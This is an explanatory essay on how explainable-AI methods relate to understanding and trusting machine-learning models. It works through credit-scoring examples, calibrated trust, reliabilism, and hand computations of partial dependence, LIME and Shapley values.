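# Understanding, trust and explanations of machine-learning models in accountability and fairness review

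## What does it mean to understand a model, and what does it mean to trust one?

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning inputs into an output. A training program creates the rule by adjusting a large set of numbers until the outputs fit a collection of past cases. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients are in danger, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. Often a person still signs off on the decision and has to judge how far to rely on a model whose workings they cannot follow. Research in explainable AI (XAI) tries to help by producing explanations, meaning information for a person about why a model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Researchers hope that explanations will let people understand models and trust the right ones, and help outsiders question decisions and spot unfair treatment.

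"Understanding" and "trusting" a model can each mean several things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. A bank's credit model uses five facts about an applicant: income, the share of income spent on debts, recent late payments, the age of the oldest account, and postcode. It estimates the chance that the applicant will default (fail to repay), and the bank lends when the estimate is below 20 percent. The average applicant's estimate is 12 percent. Clara spends 45 percent of her income on debts and has two recent late payments. Her estimate is 26 percent, and a loan officer must decide whether to turn her down.

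Suppose the model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a short run of yes-or-no questions that ends in one of eight numbers, and the estimate is the sum of the 500 numbers that Clara's answers lead to. Anyone can read a single tree, but the sum is hard to understand because the inputs interact. A late payment may matter a great deal when the oldest account is one year old and hardly at all when it is fifteen, and the size of that difference may vary with postcode. So a late payment has no single effect on the estimate. The bank's engineers can print all 4,000 numbers and still be unable to state the rule in a usable form.

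Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished this kind of opacity from two more ordinary kinds, deliberate secrecy and a reader's lack of technical training. Publishing the model would end the secrecy, and a programming course would provide the training, but neither would make 4,000 interacting numbers much easier to understand. Modern language models have billions of such numbers. According to Computer Weekly in February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report called the behavior that general-purpose models develop "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

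### What "understanding" can mean

A loan officer who claims to understand the model might mean that he knows its rule. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, defined this kind of understanding more precisely. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through every calculation from the inputs and the model's numbers in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, number and step has a meaning that a person can grasp. Lipton also described *algorithmic transparency*, which concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it settles on a single solution. Researchers still use these distinctions. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees so that they stay simulatable.

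Lipton pointed out that, by these tests, no family of models is inherently readable. A weighted sum over thousands of inputs, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can be misleading. For example, the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or a weak immune system.

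The officer might instead mean that he can predict the model's outputs. After two years at the desk, he may be able to guess its output for most applicants without knowing anything about decision trees. This skill is real but narrower than it sounds. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, describe an experiment in which laypeople estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. People who saw two inputs with visible weights were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on typical apartments, where following the model would have helped, they followed it no more closely than the other participants did.

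Or he might mean that he knows why the model gave Clara 26 percent. Philosophers call this "understanding-why", and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto of open problems in the field, suggests that it may be a different state of mind from understanding the model as a whole. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether the two reduce to the same abilities. The question is still open, and it matters in practice because a person could understand the reason for one refusal and have no idea what the model would do with the next applicant. Buschmeier and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, instead distinguish comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, from enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something, and they allow degrees of both. Clara wants to know how to get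 the loan, which is a matter of enabledness, and may care little about comprehension.

### Kinds of explanation

One way to help people understand a model is to use an inherently interpretable one, simple enough for a person to read its actual rule. The bank could replace its 500 trees with a scorecard that adds points for each late payment and for a high debt share, and refuse applicants whose total exceeds a fixed limit. Real lenders do something close to this. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach cite evidence that simple models are nearly as accurate as complicated ones on many tasks, so the bank might not lose much accuracy by switching.

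The alternative is to keep the complicated model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes once the model is finished. Some post-hoc explanations are global and describe the model's behaviour overall, such as a small decision tree trained to imitate the large model. Most are local and explain one output, and they can fail to apply to even slightly different inputs. Lipton observes that changing a single pixel of an image may produce a very different saliency map, which is a picture marking the parts of the image that most affect the model's output.

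The bank could give Clara several kinds of local explanation for its refusal. A feature attribution states how much each input contributed to the estimate. Clara's estimate is 14 points above the average, and the attribution might assign +7 of those points to debt share, +4 to late payments, +3 to postcode, +2 to account age and −2 to income. (SHAP, a widely used method, divides the total using a rule from game theory.) A counterfactual explanation states which change to the inputs would have changed the decision. If 30 percent of Clara's income had gone on debts instead of 45, the estimate would have been 19 percent and the bank would have lent. An example-based explanation presents similar cases, such as five past borrowers much like Clara, three of whom defaulted.

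If the bank used a language model, it could also ask for a written rationale, which is the model's own statement of its reasons in ordinary language. The rationale may read well but have little to do with the computation behind the answer. It would then lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Lipton raised this worry in 2016 about a system that learned to explain a game-playing program by imitating human players' explanations. Its explanations could sound plausible and still misdescribe the program.

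### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Research on trust in machines began well before XAI, with studies of autopilots and factory control rooms. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later authors often cite, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. It treats reliance as behaviour, the observable act of following the system's output. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

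In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gave an equally influential definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See objected that this definition doesn't separate trust from the other things that shape behaviour, such as workload and self-confidence.

The loan office example shows why trust should be distinguished from reliance. An officer may doubt the model but follow it anyway because overruling it means an hour of paperwork. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, allow for such cases, where people have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Another officer may praise the model in a staff survey but often override it. Scharowski and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, warn that researchers who use only questionnaires can draw false conclusions about what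 people will do.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is the system's actual fitness for a given task. Suppose the bank has compared the model's verdicts with the known outcomes of 1,000 past loans, and 900 verdicts were right. That figure does not depend on how the officer feels about the model. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) write in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that trustworthiness influences trust but does not fully determine it, and that people often trust systems that do not merit it.

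Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's actual reliability. Too much trust can lead to over-reliance, where people follow wrong advice. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Too little trust can lead to under-reliance, where people reject right advice, as when paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers. Lee and See's advice was to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They allowed that a simpler and less capable system might sometimes be the better choice if people could tell when to rely on it.

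A model's overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Of the bank's 1,000 past loans, 800 went to salaried employees and 200 to the self-employed. The model was right for 760 of the salaried borrowers (95 percent) and 140 of the self-employed (70 percent), or 90 percent overall. An officer who treats it as 90 percent reliable for everyone trusts it slightly too little with salaried applicants and far too much with the self-employed. Lee and See use two terms to describe this kind of failure. Trust has *specificity* when it attaches to particular functions or situations and not just to the system as a whole. It has *resolution* when large differences in capability produce correspondingly large differences in trust. If the officer's confidence drops only from 90 to 88 percent when an applicant is self-employed, his trust has poor resolution.

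Visser and colleagues suggest that a single scale from distrust to trust may be too crude. They favour treating distrust as a separate dimension, so that a person can both trust and distrust a model a great deal. The officer, for example, might use the model for every application but double-check every refusal of a self-employed applicant. This is an attractive account of sensible use, but they concede that research on it has mostly restated common sense rather than tested it. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) traced the idea of "appropriate" trust back to the 1980s in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* and found no agreed definition.

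Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Calibration compares a person's trust with how often the system is right, so it requires a way to tell what is right. That works for well-defined problems, which they call small-world. In large-world problems, the goals and options are unsettled, and there are no established correct answers to check against. The bank faces both kinds. Whether Clara would default is a well-defined question, although the bank will only learn the answer if it lends to her. Whether it ought to offer her a smaller loan, or wait six months, is much less well defined, and an officer whose trust is well calibrated could still get it badly wrong.

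### When trust is warranted

Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word for machines. On a widely held view, trust is reliance plus some extra factor, and *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) describes an ongoing dispute over whether artefacts can be trusted in this sense. Someone who relies on a stool, for example, is not betrayed when it collapses. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) answer in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people do attribute intentions to AI systems, rightly or wrongly, so calling the relationship "reliance" leaves part of it out.

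A person trusts a model only if they accept being vulnerable to what it does, which requires them to see a bad outcome as both possible and unwelcome. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a loan officer, for whom a wrong score may mean that the borrower defaults. The applicant risks being denied a loan she deserves or paying too much interest on it. When nothing is at stake, there is no trust to measure, so Jacovi and colleagues conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

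They next ask what the person trusts the model *to do*. They call this the contract, a specific behaviour that the person expects, whether or not anyone has written it down. The officer's contract might be that the model catches most applicants who will default. Clara's might be that it applies the same standard to her as to people in other postcodes. A model can fulfil one of these contracts and break the other, so "do you trust the model?" is an incomplete question. On this account, someone trusts a model when they believe it can fulfil a given contract and accept vulnerability on that basis, and distrusts it when they believe it cannot and withhold acceptance for that reason. An officer who has never heard of the model neither trusts nor distrusts it.

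Contracts also clarify what it means to trust a model to be correct. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss overall but is right more often on some kinds of cases than others. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, a user has good reason to trust the model on the cases it handles better, though its accuracy has not changed. Lee and See had reported similar findings about control-room operators. Operators kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, and a small unpredictable error damaged trust more than a large constant one.

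Trust is *warranted*, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, if the model's trustworthiness causes it. We can test this by imagining a change to the model. If the officer trusts it because the screen looks professional, he would trust a much worse model behind the same screen just as much, so his trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. An experimenter could also measure people's trust, secretly make the model better or worse, and measure again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

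Sociologists usually consider trust between people justified if the trusted person did not betray it. Jacovi and colleagues depart from this partly because they consider a model's capabilities, unlike a person's, to be well defined. That assumption seems reasonable for a credit model, but it is harder to justify for a general-purpose language model whose developers struggle to predict its behaviour.

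Warranted trust can have two kinds of cause. It is *intrinsic* when the person understands the model's true reasoning process and that process matches their prior idea of good reasoning. The officer's trust goes up when he sees that debts and late payments count against Clara, as he thinks they should. It may go down again when he sees the three points for postcode. Both conditions are necessary. A newcomer who doesn't know how to judge credit gains no intrinsic trust from even the plainest scorecard, because he has no prior idea of good reasoning to compare it with. And if an attribution misstates what the model did, agreeing with it does not count as intrinsic trust, however sensible the attribution looks.

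*Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour: its results on test cases, its record in use, or the word of an expert who has examined it. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as trust in the evaluation, which is only as good as the match between the test cases and future ones. A thousand loans from years of steady growth are weak evidence of how the model will perform in a recession, and they include no one the bank turned away. Evaluators can also build a test around one particular contract, such as by comparing the model's errors across ethnic groups. An officer who accepts such results can have warranted trust in the model without reading any of its 500 trees.

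## Why are understanding and trust hard to separate?

Many people ask for explanations when they want to trust a model, which would be odd if good results were enough to warrant trust. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust alongside ethical principles for AI. Of these, 108 discussed trust in connection with transparency and explainability. Accountability and reliability came next, with 23 papers each. Many of the papers assumed that explanations "build trust", but few offered clear evidence.

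There is a reasonable argument behind the assumption, and it has five steps:

1. People bear the consequences of a model's outputs. If the model is wrong about Clara, either she loses a loan she would have repaid or the bank loses its money.
2. A test score covers only data like the test data.
3. A model can score well for reasons that will fail in use.
4. Seeing the model's reasons is one way to find this out.
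5. So the people who must rely on the model ask to understand it.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Suppose the largest employer in Clara's postcode closed some years ago and many of her neighbours then defaulted, so the model learned to add risk for that postcode. The bank's 1,000 test loans come from the same years, so the postcode rule improves the test score. Then a new employer moves in. The rule now overstates the risk of lending to Clara's neighbours, but the 90 percent figure in the bank's files does not change. An officer who sees three points for postcode can at least ask why they are there, and anyone who knows the district could tell him.

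According to the fourth step, seeing the reasons is just one way to find the fault. The bank could also test the model on last month's loans, or on loans from another region. So the argument shows why it is sensible to want to understand a model, but not that anyone has to understand it.

### One need or two?

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguished trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. They held that both kinds of trust depend on how well a person understands the model's behaviour. Their paper introduced LIME, a widely used post-hoc explanation method. To explain how a model classified a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with some words missing and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a short list of weighted words that roughly reproduces those outputs,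 giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a test of LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, on a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model was right about 94 percent of the messages held back from training, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave heavy weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism group. The held-back messages came from the same collection and shared its quirks, so relying on these words raised the model's measured accuracy and made it look more trustworthy than it was. When the researchers removed the message headers, the model relied instead on the names of frequent posters, which would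 not have helped it classify messages from anywhere else.

Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. Someone looking only at the predictions would struggle to notice this. An explanation that listed the ID number among the features behind a prediction would reveal it.

In both cases the explanation should lower a person's trust. This makes Ribeiro and colleagues' position a little unstable. They present explanations both as a way to get people to trust and use machine learning and as a way to find out whether people should. These two aims conflict unless the model is good. Ribeiro and colleagues start from the need for trust and treat understanding as the means of deciding whether to grant it.

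Patrick Hall, who worked at the machine-learning company H2O.ai, called understanding and trust "related, but not identical, goals" in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018). He thought explanations should produce understanding. To build more trust, he recommended that practitioners also debug the model and check whether it gives worse results to some demographic groups.

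A year later, Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, gave examples of understanding without trust and of trust without understanding. For the first, they trained a model on a public dataset of credit-card customers to predict who would default. A feature attribution showed that the model relied heavily on the customer's most recent repayment status. Its errors showed that it relied on this too heavily. It often failed to predict default by customers who had just paid on time, or payment by customers who had recently been late. Hall and colleagues concluded that the model was explainable but probably not trustworthy. For the second, they pointed to the neural networks that financial firms used to detect fraud years before good explanation methods were widely available. The firms trusted the networks when they performed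 well.

In the credit-card example, the attribution couldn't have exposed the fault by itself. Lenders expect recent late payments to matter, so a loan officer who saw that input at the top of the list would probably have accepted it. Only a comparison with what customers actually did showed that the model gave late payments too much weight.

### Trust without understanding

People rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients follow the advice of doctors whose reasoning they couldn't reproduce.

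Convincing explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of how cancer spreads implied that removing as much tissue as possible would stop it coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Some medical ethicists conclude from this history that careful testing matters more than explanation, at least where knowledge of causes is as patchy as it is in medicine. If a hospital picks a simple model over a more accurate black box, it may miss diseases that the black box would have caught. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability but reports the accusation that putting it first may be a "lethal prejudice".

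Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, gives this view a philosophical basis. In the philosopher Alvin Goldman's version, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup today is a better sign of a good cup tomorrow if it came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine made it by luck.

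Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. A large simulation runs through far more steps than any person could follow or check. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could never believe any. Durán and Formanek answer that scientists are justified in believing the results if the simulation produces trustworthy ones most of the time, and they name four sources of evidence that it does:

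- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers check whether differently built models agree. In one case, they compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one built on movement between populations.
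- *A history of successes and failures.*
- *Expert knowledge.* Durán and Formanek consider this weak by itself, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Unlike Goldman, they also require a researcher who thinks that a checking procedure is reliable to be able to give reasons for thinking so. This raises the question of where the chain of reasons ends, which they say they can't answer.

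Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to medical AI. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses and argue that medical staff are justified in believing a dose is right because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

They also argue that explanations can't do what people want them to do. Suppose a second algorithm draws a heat map or a decision tree to show how the first one works. The doctor now has an appealing picture, but she still needs a reason to believe the second algorithm, just as she did with the first. It may be as opaque as the first, and may leave out variables that matter.

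This is a good objection to accepting post-hoc explanations without checking them, but it is weaker than it seems. It hardly applies to a short scorecard, whose rule can be read without a second algorithm. And if a track record can justify belief in an opaque model, it can presumably justify belief in an opaque explainer too. Researchers can test a heat map by changing an input it marks as important and seeing whether the output changes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can give clinicians a better working understanding of a system and make clinicians and AI more accurate together.

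Even Durán and Jongsma propose transparency as an additional sign of reliability, and they call it "necessary, although not sufficient". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency. The more plausible reading is that insight into how a model works is one kind of evidence of its reliability among others.

Programmers can verify that a climate simulation solves the equations it is supposed to solve, but the bank's 500 trees aren't supposed to implement any known equation of creditworthiness. Durán and Jongsma accept that some of the indicators need adjusting for AI. If verification is less useful for learned models, trust in them has to depend more on validation and the track record.

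### Is interpretability the right goal?

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that there is a general "black box problem" to solve. She argues that words like "interpretability" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those goals, which researchers overlook when they treat interpretability as the problem rather than as one possible solution.

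The bank's self-employed customers illustrate her point. Counting the model's errors showed that it works much worse for them than for salaried borrowers, and nobody had to interpret its trees to find this out.

But the bank could run that count only because someone had thought of the question. It is hard to imagine anyone deciding in advance to test whether a model tells Christians from atheists by the word "Posting". Explanations can suggest worries that nobody had yet, and Krishnan's approach can easily miss this use. Once someone has the worry, Krishnan is probably right that a direct test is often the better way to settle it.

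### What a track record needs

Reliabilism works best when conditions are stable. Durán and Formanek say that a process which is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, "all things being equal", but in practice conditions often differ. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system for advising on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Kearns (2022) gives an everyday example in *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate thesis in philosophy. Kearns lent his car to a friend who had passed his driving test in a quiet suburb, which didn't show that he could drive in a city, and the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco.

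Applying a model's record to new conditions requires judging whether they resemble the old ones in the ways that matter, which depends on what the model uses. An officer who knows that the model relies on postcode will pay attention when a large employer opens or closes, but one who knows only the 90 percent figure can't tell which changes to watch for. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the cases it learned from, or to help clinicians make good decisions with it.

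To judge a model by its track record, people also need to see its failures. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so Clara's refusal can't count against the model. A model could turn away thousands of good borrowers and keep an excellent record on the loans it approved. Researchers avoid this problem in drug trials by comparing patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. The bank could do something similar by lending to a random sample of the people the model rejects, but it would have to accept some losses.

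So the comparison with aspirin is weaker than it looks. Aspirin has a long record across many kinds of patients, and its failures are fairly easy to see. A model that reads scans can be in the same position if doctors later learn whether each patient had the disease, but the bank's model is not in that position.

Durán and Jongsma conclude that an algorithm's reliability can justify doctors in believing its output but not, by itself, in acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups could accept the algorithm's estimate and say that they were putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some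 of Durán and Jongsma's case compelling but saw reasons for fear in the gap between believing and acting. Blackman, reviewing the arguments for and against requiring explainability in medicine, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but thinks it doesn't extend to every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### Understanding without trust

Sometimes a person should trust a model less because they understand it, as the officer may when he notices the three points for postcode. A large penalty for Clara's postcode would give him the same reason to withdraw his trust, and a clearer layout would make that reason easier to see. A bank that published the scorecard to gain people's trust might therefore fail to gain it.

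Understanding a model better can also leave a user's trust in it unchanged. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez imagines a user who has a consistently accurate model and a clear post-hoc explanation of its behaviour. He argues that this isn't enough to produce trust, which also depends on the user's interests, goals, resources and attitude to risk. He therefore denies that there is any simple correlation between explanation and trust. Two lenders could understand the same attribution for Clara equally well, but the one with large reserves might follow the model while the one that a few bad loans could ruin might not.

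Páez reaches this conclusion partly because he takes trust to involve a decision to accept an output and act on it. Lee and See would call much of that reliance, and would expect money and risk to affect it. In their terms, both lenders could trust the model equally while only one can bear the risk of relying on it. But the idea that explanations produce trust fails on either definition, because an explanation can also destroy trust, as it does for the officer reading the bad scorecard.

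Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives a reason to think that understanding and trust may even compete. It describes a form of trust, in objects as well as agents, in which a person stops questioning whether a thing will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope stops thinking about whether it will hold. Someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the appointments it lists without questioning them.

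On this account, an officer who checks the reasons behind every one of the model's estimates doesn't trust the model. Kearns, who builds on Nguyen's work, compares this with "never trust, always verify", a computer security principle under which a network keeps checking every device. He thinks living this way would be disastrous. Nobody has time to check how their dentist reads an X-ray or how the butcher makes the sausages, so we have to act on incomplete evidence, and that means trusting.

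Duenser and Douglas discuss a similar argument about AI, that people who can see what a system is doing face less uncertainty and so have less need to trust it. Transparency may therefore be better suited to managing a lack of trust than to creating trust. They add that someone given an explanation still has to trust the developer to have represented the system accurately.

An explanation can lead to trust or take its place, depending on when someone reads it. A climber who inspects her rope on the ground and finds it sound has good grounds for trusting it, and can then stop thinking about it. If she inspected every inch on the way up, the inspection would be taking the place of trust. Similarly, the officer might study thirty attributions before he starts using the model, or read one for every applicant. Both are reasonable, but only the first could lead to trust in Nguyen's sense. People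 who say that explanations build trust often don't say which of these uses they mean.

### When explanation fails

An explanation is not always available to someone who wants it, though the argument so far has assumed that it is. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that an explanation can fail even when both sides want it to succeed. The model represents what a person or an AI system knows as a network of concepts, with links between those that fit together. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find one that the listener already has and lead the listener along the links from it to the new one. A biologist explaining protein folding to a computer scientist could start from optimization, which they both know about, if she thinks of it.

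Suppose the explainer's network has *n* concepts and the listener shares *k* of them, but neither knows which. The explainer tries one concept at a time. In the simplest version of the model, every concept in her network links to every other, so each attempt is like drawing a ball from an urn without putting it back. The expected number of attempts before she hits a shared concept is

*n* / (*k* + 1).

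With 300 concepts, 2 of them shared, she needs 100 attempts on average. She needs 30 if 9 are shared and 10 if 29 are shared, so a few more shared concepts help most when there are very few to begin with.

Each attempt takes up time for both of them, and they gain only if the explanation succeeds. Every failure also suggests that they have less in common than they had hoped. Suppose they start out thinking that every possible amount of shared understanding is equally likely. Their chance of success is then one half on the first attempt and, if that fails, about one third on the second. If success is worth 10 and the time spent on each attempt is worth 4, the first attempt is worth making because its expected benefit is 5, but the second isn't because its expected benefit is about 3.3. They would be rational to give up after one failure, even though they might have found a shared concept by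 continuing.

Two further results follow. People who are confident about how much common ground they share keep trying for longer, because one failure does little to change their minds. And for the same amount of common ground, an explainer who knows more is less likely to succeed at first, because she has more concepts to search through. Truong and colleagues think this creates a tension for AI, because the broad knowledge that makes a system valuable also makes its outputs harder to explain.

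The model shows that honest, willing people who share some knowledge can still fail to explain things to each other. It doesn't show how often this happens, and "inevitable" seems too strong. The model's explainer searches almost blindly, whereas a real one can ask what the listener already knows, and a single answer may rule out dozens of bad starting points. Truong and colleagues regard the fully linked network as the most favourable case for explanation, but it may not be. In a sparser network, the shared concepts might lie next to the one that needs explaining, and a local search would then find them quickly. In other respects the model makes explaining easier than it is in practice. The listener accepts any chain of links, however long, and the explainer always has a real explanation to offer, whereas the engineers behind the 500 trees may not have one that fits into concepts anybody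 uses.

When explanation fails, people can reject the output or accept it on trust. Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute, because someone who accepts a result on trust can't connect it with what they already know, and so can't easily adapt it or pass it on. An officer who takes Clara's 26 percent on trust can't tell her how to bring it down. Truong and colleagues also worry that people will come to trust language models because of fluent but spurious explanations, and will then ask for fewer explanations. They propose that AI systems build up verifiable track records in particular fields, much as calculators have. This proposal is close to the reliabilist view, and it likewise requires that conditions stay roughly the same and that somebody can see the failures.

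The five-step argument therefore supports only the conclusion that understanding a model is one source of evidence about whether it is trustworthy. Understanding isn't necessary for trust, since a good enough record can justify trust without it, and it isn't sufficient, since what a person learns about the model may be a reason for distrust. It is most useful when the record is limited, as it is for a new model, a changed district, or an applicant like Clara whose refusal will never show up as a mistake.

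## How is an explanation compared with what experts expect?

The loan officer could object to the three points for Clara's postcode because he already had an idea of what should count against a borrower. Reviewers can do this more systematically by finding out how a model uses each input and comparing that with what experts expect. The common methods are easiest to follow on a model small enough to work out by hand.

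Suppose the bank has a second model, for emergency loans, with three yes-or-no inputs. M is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, D is 1 if they have high debts, and Z is 1 if they live in a certain group of postcodes. The model predicts these risks of default:

| M (missed payment) | D (high debt) | Z (postcode group) | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
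| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.52, so it refuses only people with all three, including Tom. The table is the whole model, so anyone can check an explanation of Tom's refusal against it. Nobody could write out a table like this for the 500 trees that assessed Clara.

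### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input, keep the others fixed, and see how the output changes. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows this for one person as a curve of predicted risk over the possible values of the input. A missed payment raises the predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.30 for someone with low debts who lives outside the postcode group, and from 0.20 to 0.50 for someone with high debts.

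A partial dependence plot averages these curves over everyone in a dataset. If the four combinations of debt and postcode are equally common, the average risk is 0.175 when M is 0 for everyone and 0.425 when M is 1 for everyone. So a missed payment adds 0.25 on average, but it adds 0.20 for people with low debts and 0.30 for people with high debts. Hall recommends drawing both kinds of curve on one plot, because individual curves that diverge from the average often reveal an interaction like this one.

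He also warns that partial dependence can mislead when inputs are strongly correlated. If almost everyone who misses a payment also has high debts, the average for M = 1 includes many imaginary people who missed a payment but have low debts. The model had few such real cases to learn from, so its predictions for them may be poor.

Hall drew these plots for a model he had trained on the public credit-card dataset. The predicted risk was low for customers whose latest payment was on time or one month late. It jumped at two months and then levelled off. A lender could compare that shape with its experience with late payers.

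### Fitting a simpler model nearby

LIME, the method that exposed the word "Posting" in the newsgroup model, fits a simple model to altered copies of a single case. Formally, it chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + Ω(*g*).

Here *f* is the complicated model, and *π* gives more weight to altered copies of the case that are closer to the original. *L* is the weighted sum of the squared differences between the outputs of *f* and *g* on those copies. Ω penalizes complexity, in practice often by limiting how many inputs *g* may use.

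For Tom, we can make all eight copies by switching his three inputs on and off. Let each switched-off input cut a copy's weight to a quarter. The weighted sum that fits best is then

risk ≈ 0.036 + 0.28 M + 0.18 D + 0.05 Z.

This gives Tom a risk of 0.546, close to the true 0.55. A weighted sum can't represent the extra 0.10 that a missed payment and high debt add when they occur together, so LIME spreads it over the two inputs. How much each input gets depends on how much less weight LIME gives to copies that are less like Tom. If all eight copies counted equally, M would get 0.25 and D would get 0.15. If only the copies most like Tom counted, M would get nearly 0.30 and D nearly 0.20. The person running LIME chooses this weighting, and the choice doesn't change the credit model.

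Hall advises users to check how well the simple model fits before they rely on it. He tested LIME on a model trained on simulated data, where he knew the true rule. The simple model reproduced 72 percent of the variation in the complicated model's outputs near a case with a low prediction, but only 40 percent near a case with a high prediction. For a case with a mid-range prediction, the complicated model's output was 0.30 and the simple model's was 0.47.

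With images, LIME greys out patches of the picture instead of removing words, so it can't explain an output that depends on a property of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

### Dividing the total with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payout. To explain Tom's risk, we start from an applicant with none of the three marks, whose risk is 0.10, and switch on Tom's inputs one at a time until the risk reaches 0.55. The order matters because a missed payment adds more when high debt is already there, so we average what each input adds over all six orders.

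| Order | M adds | D adds | Z adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, Z | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| M, Z, D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| D, M, Z | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| D, Z, M | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Z, M, D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Z, D, M | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.15** | **0.05** |

The general formula for the value of an input *j* is

*φ*(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ].

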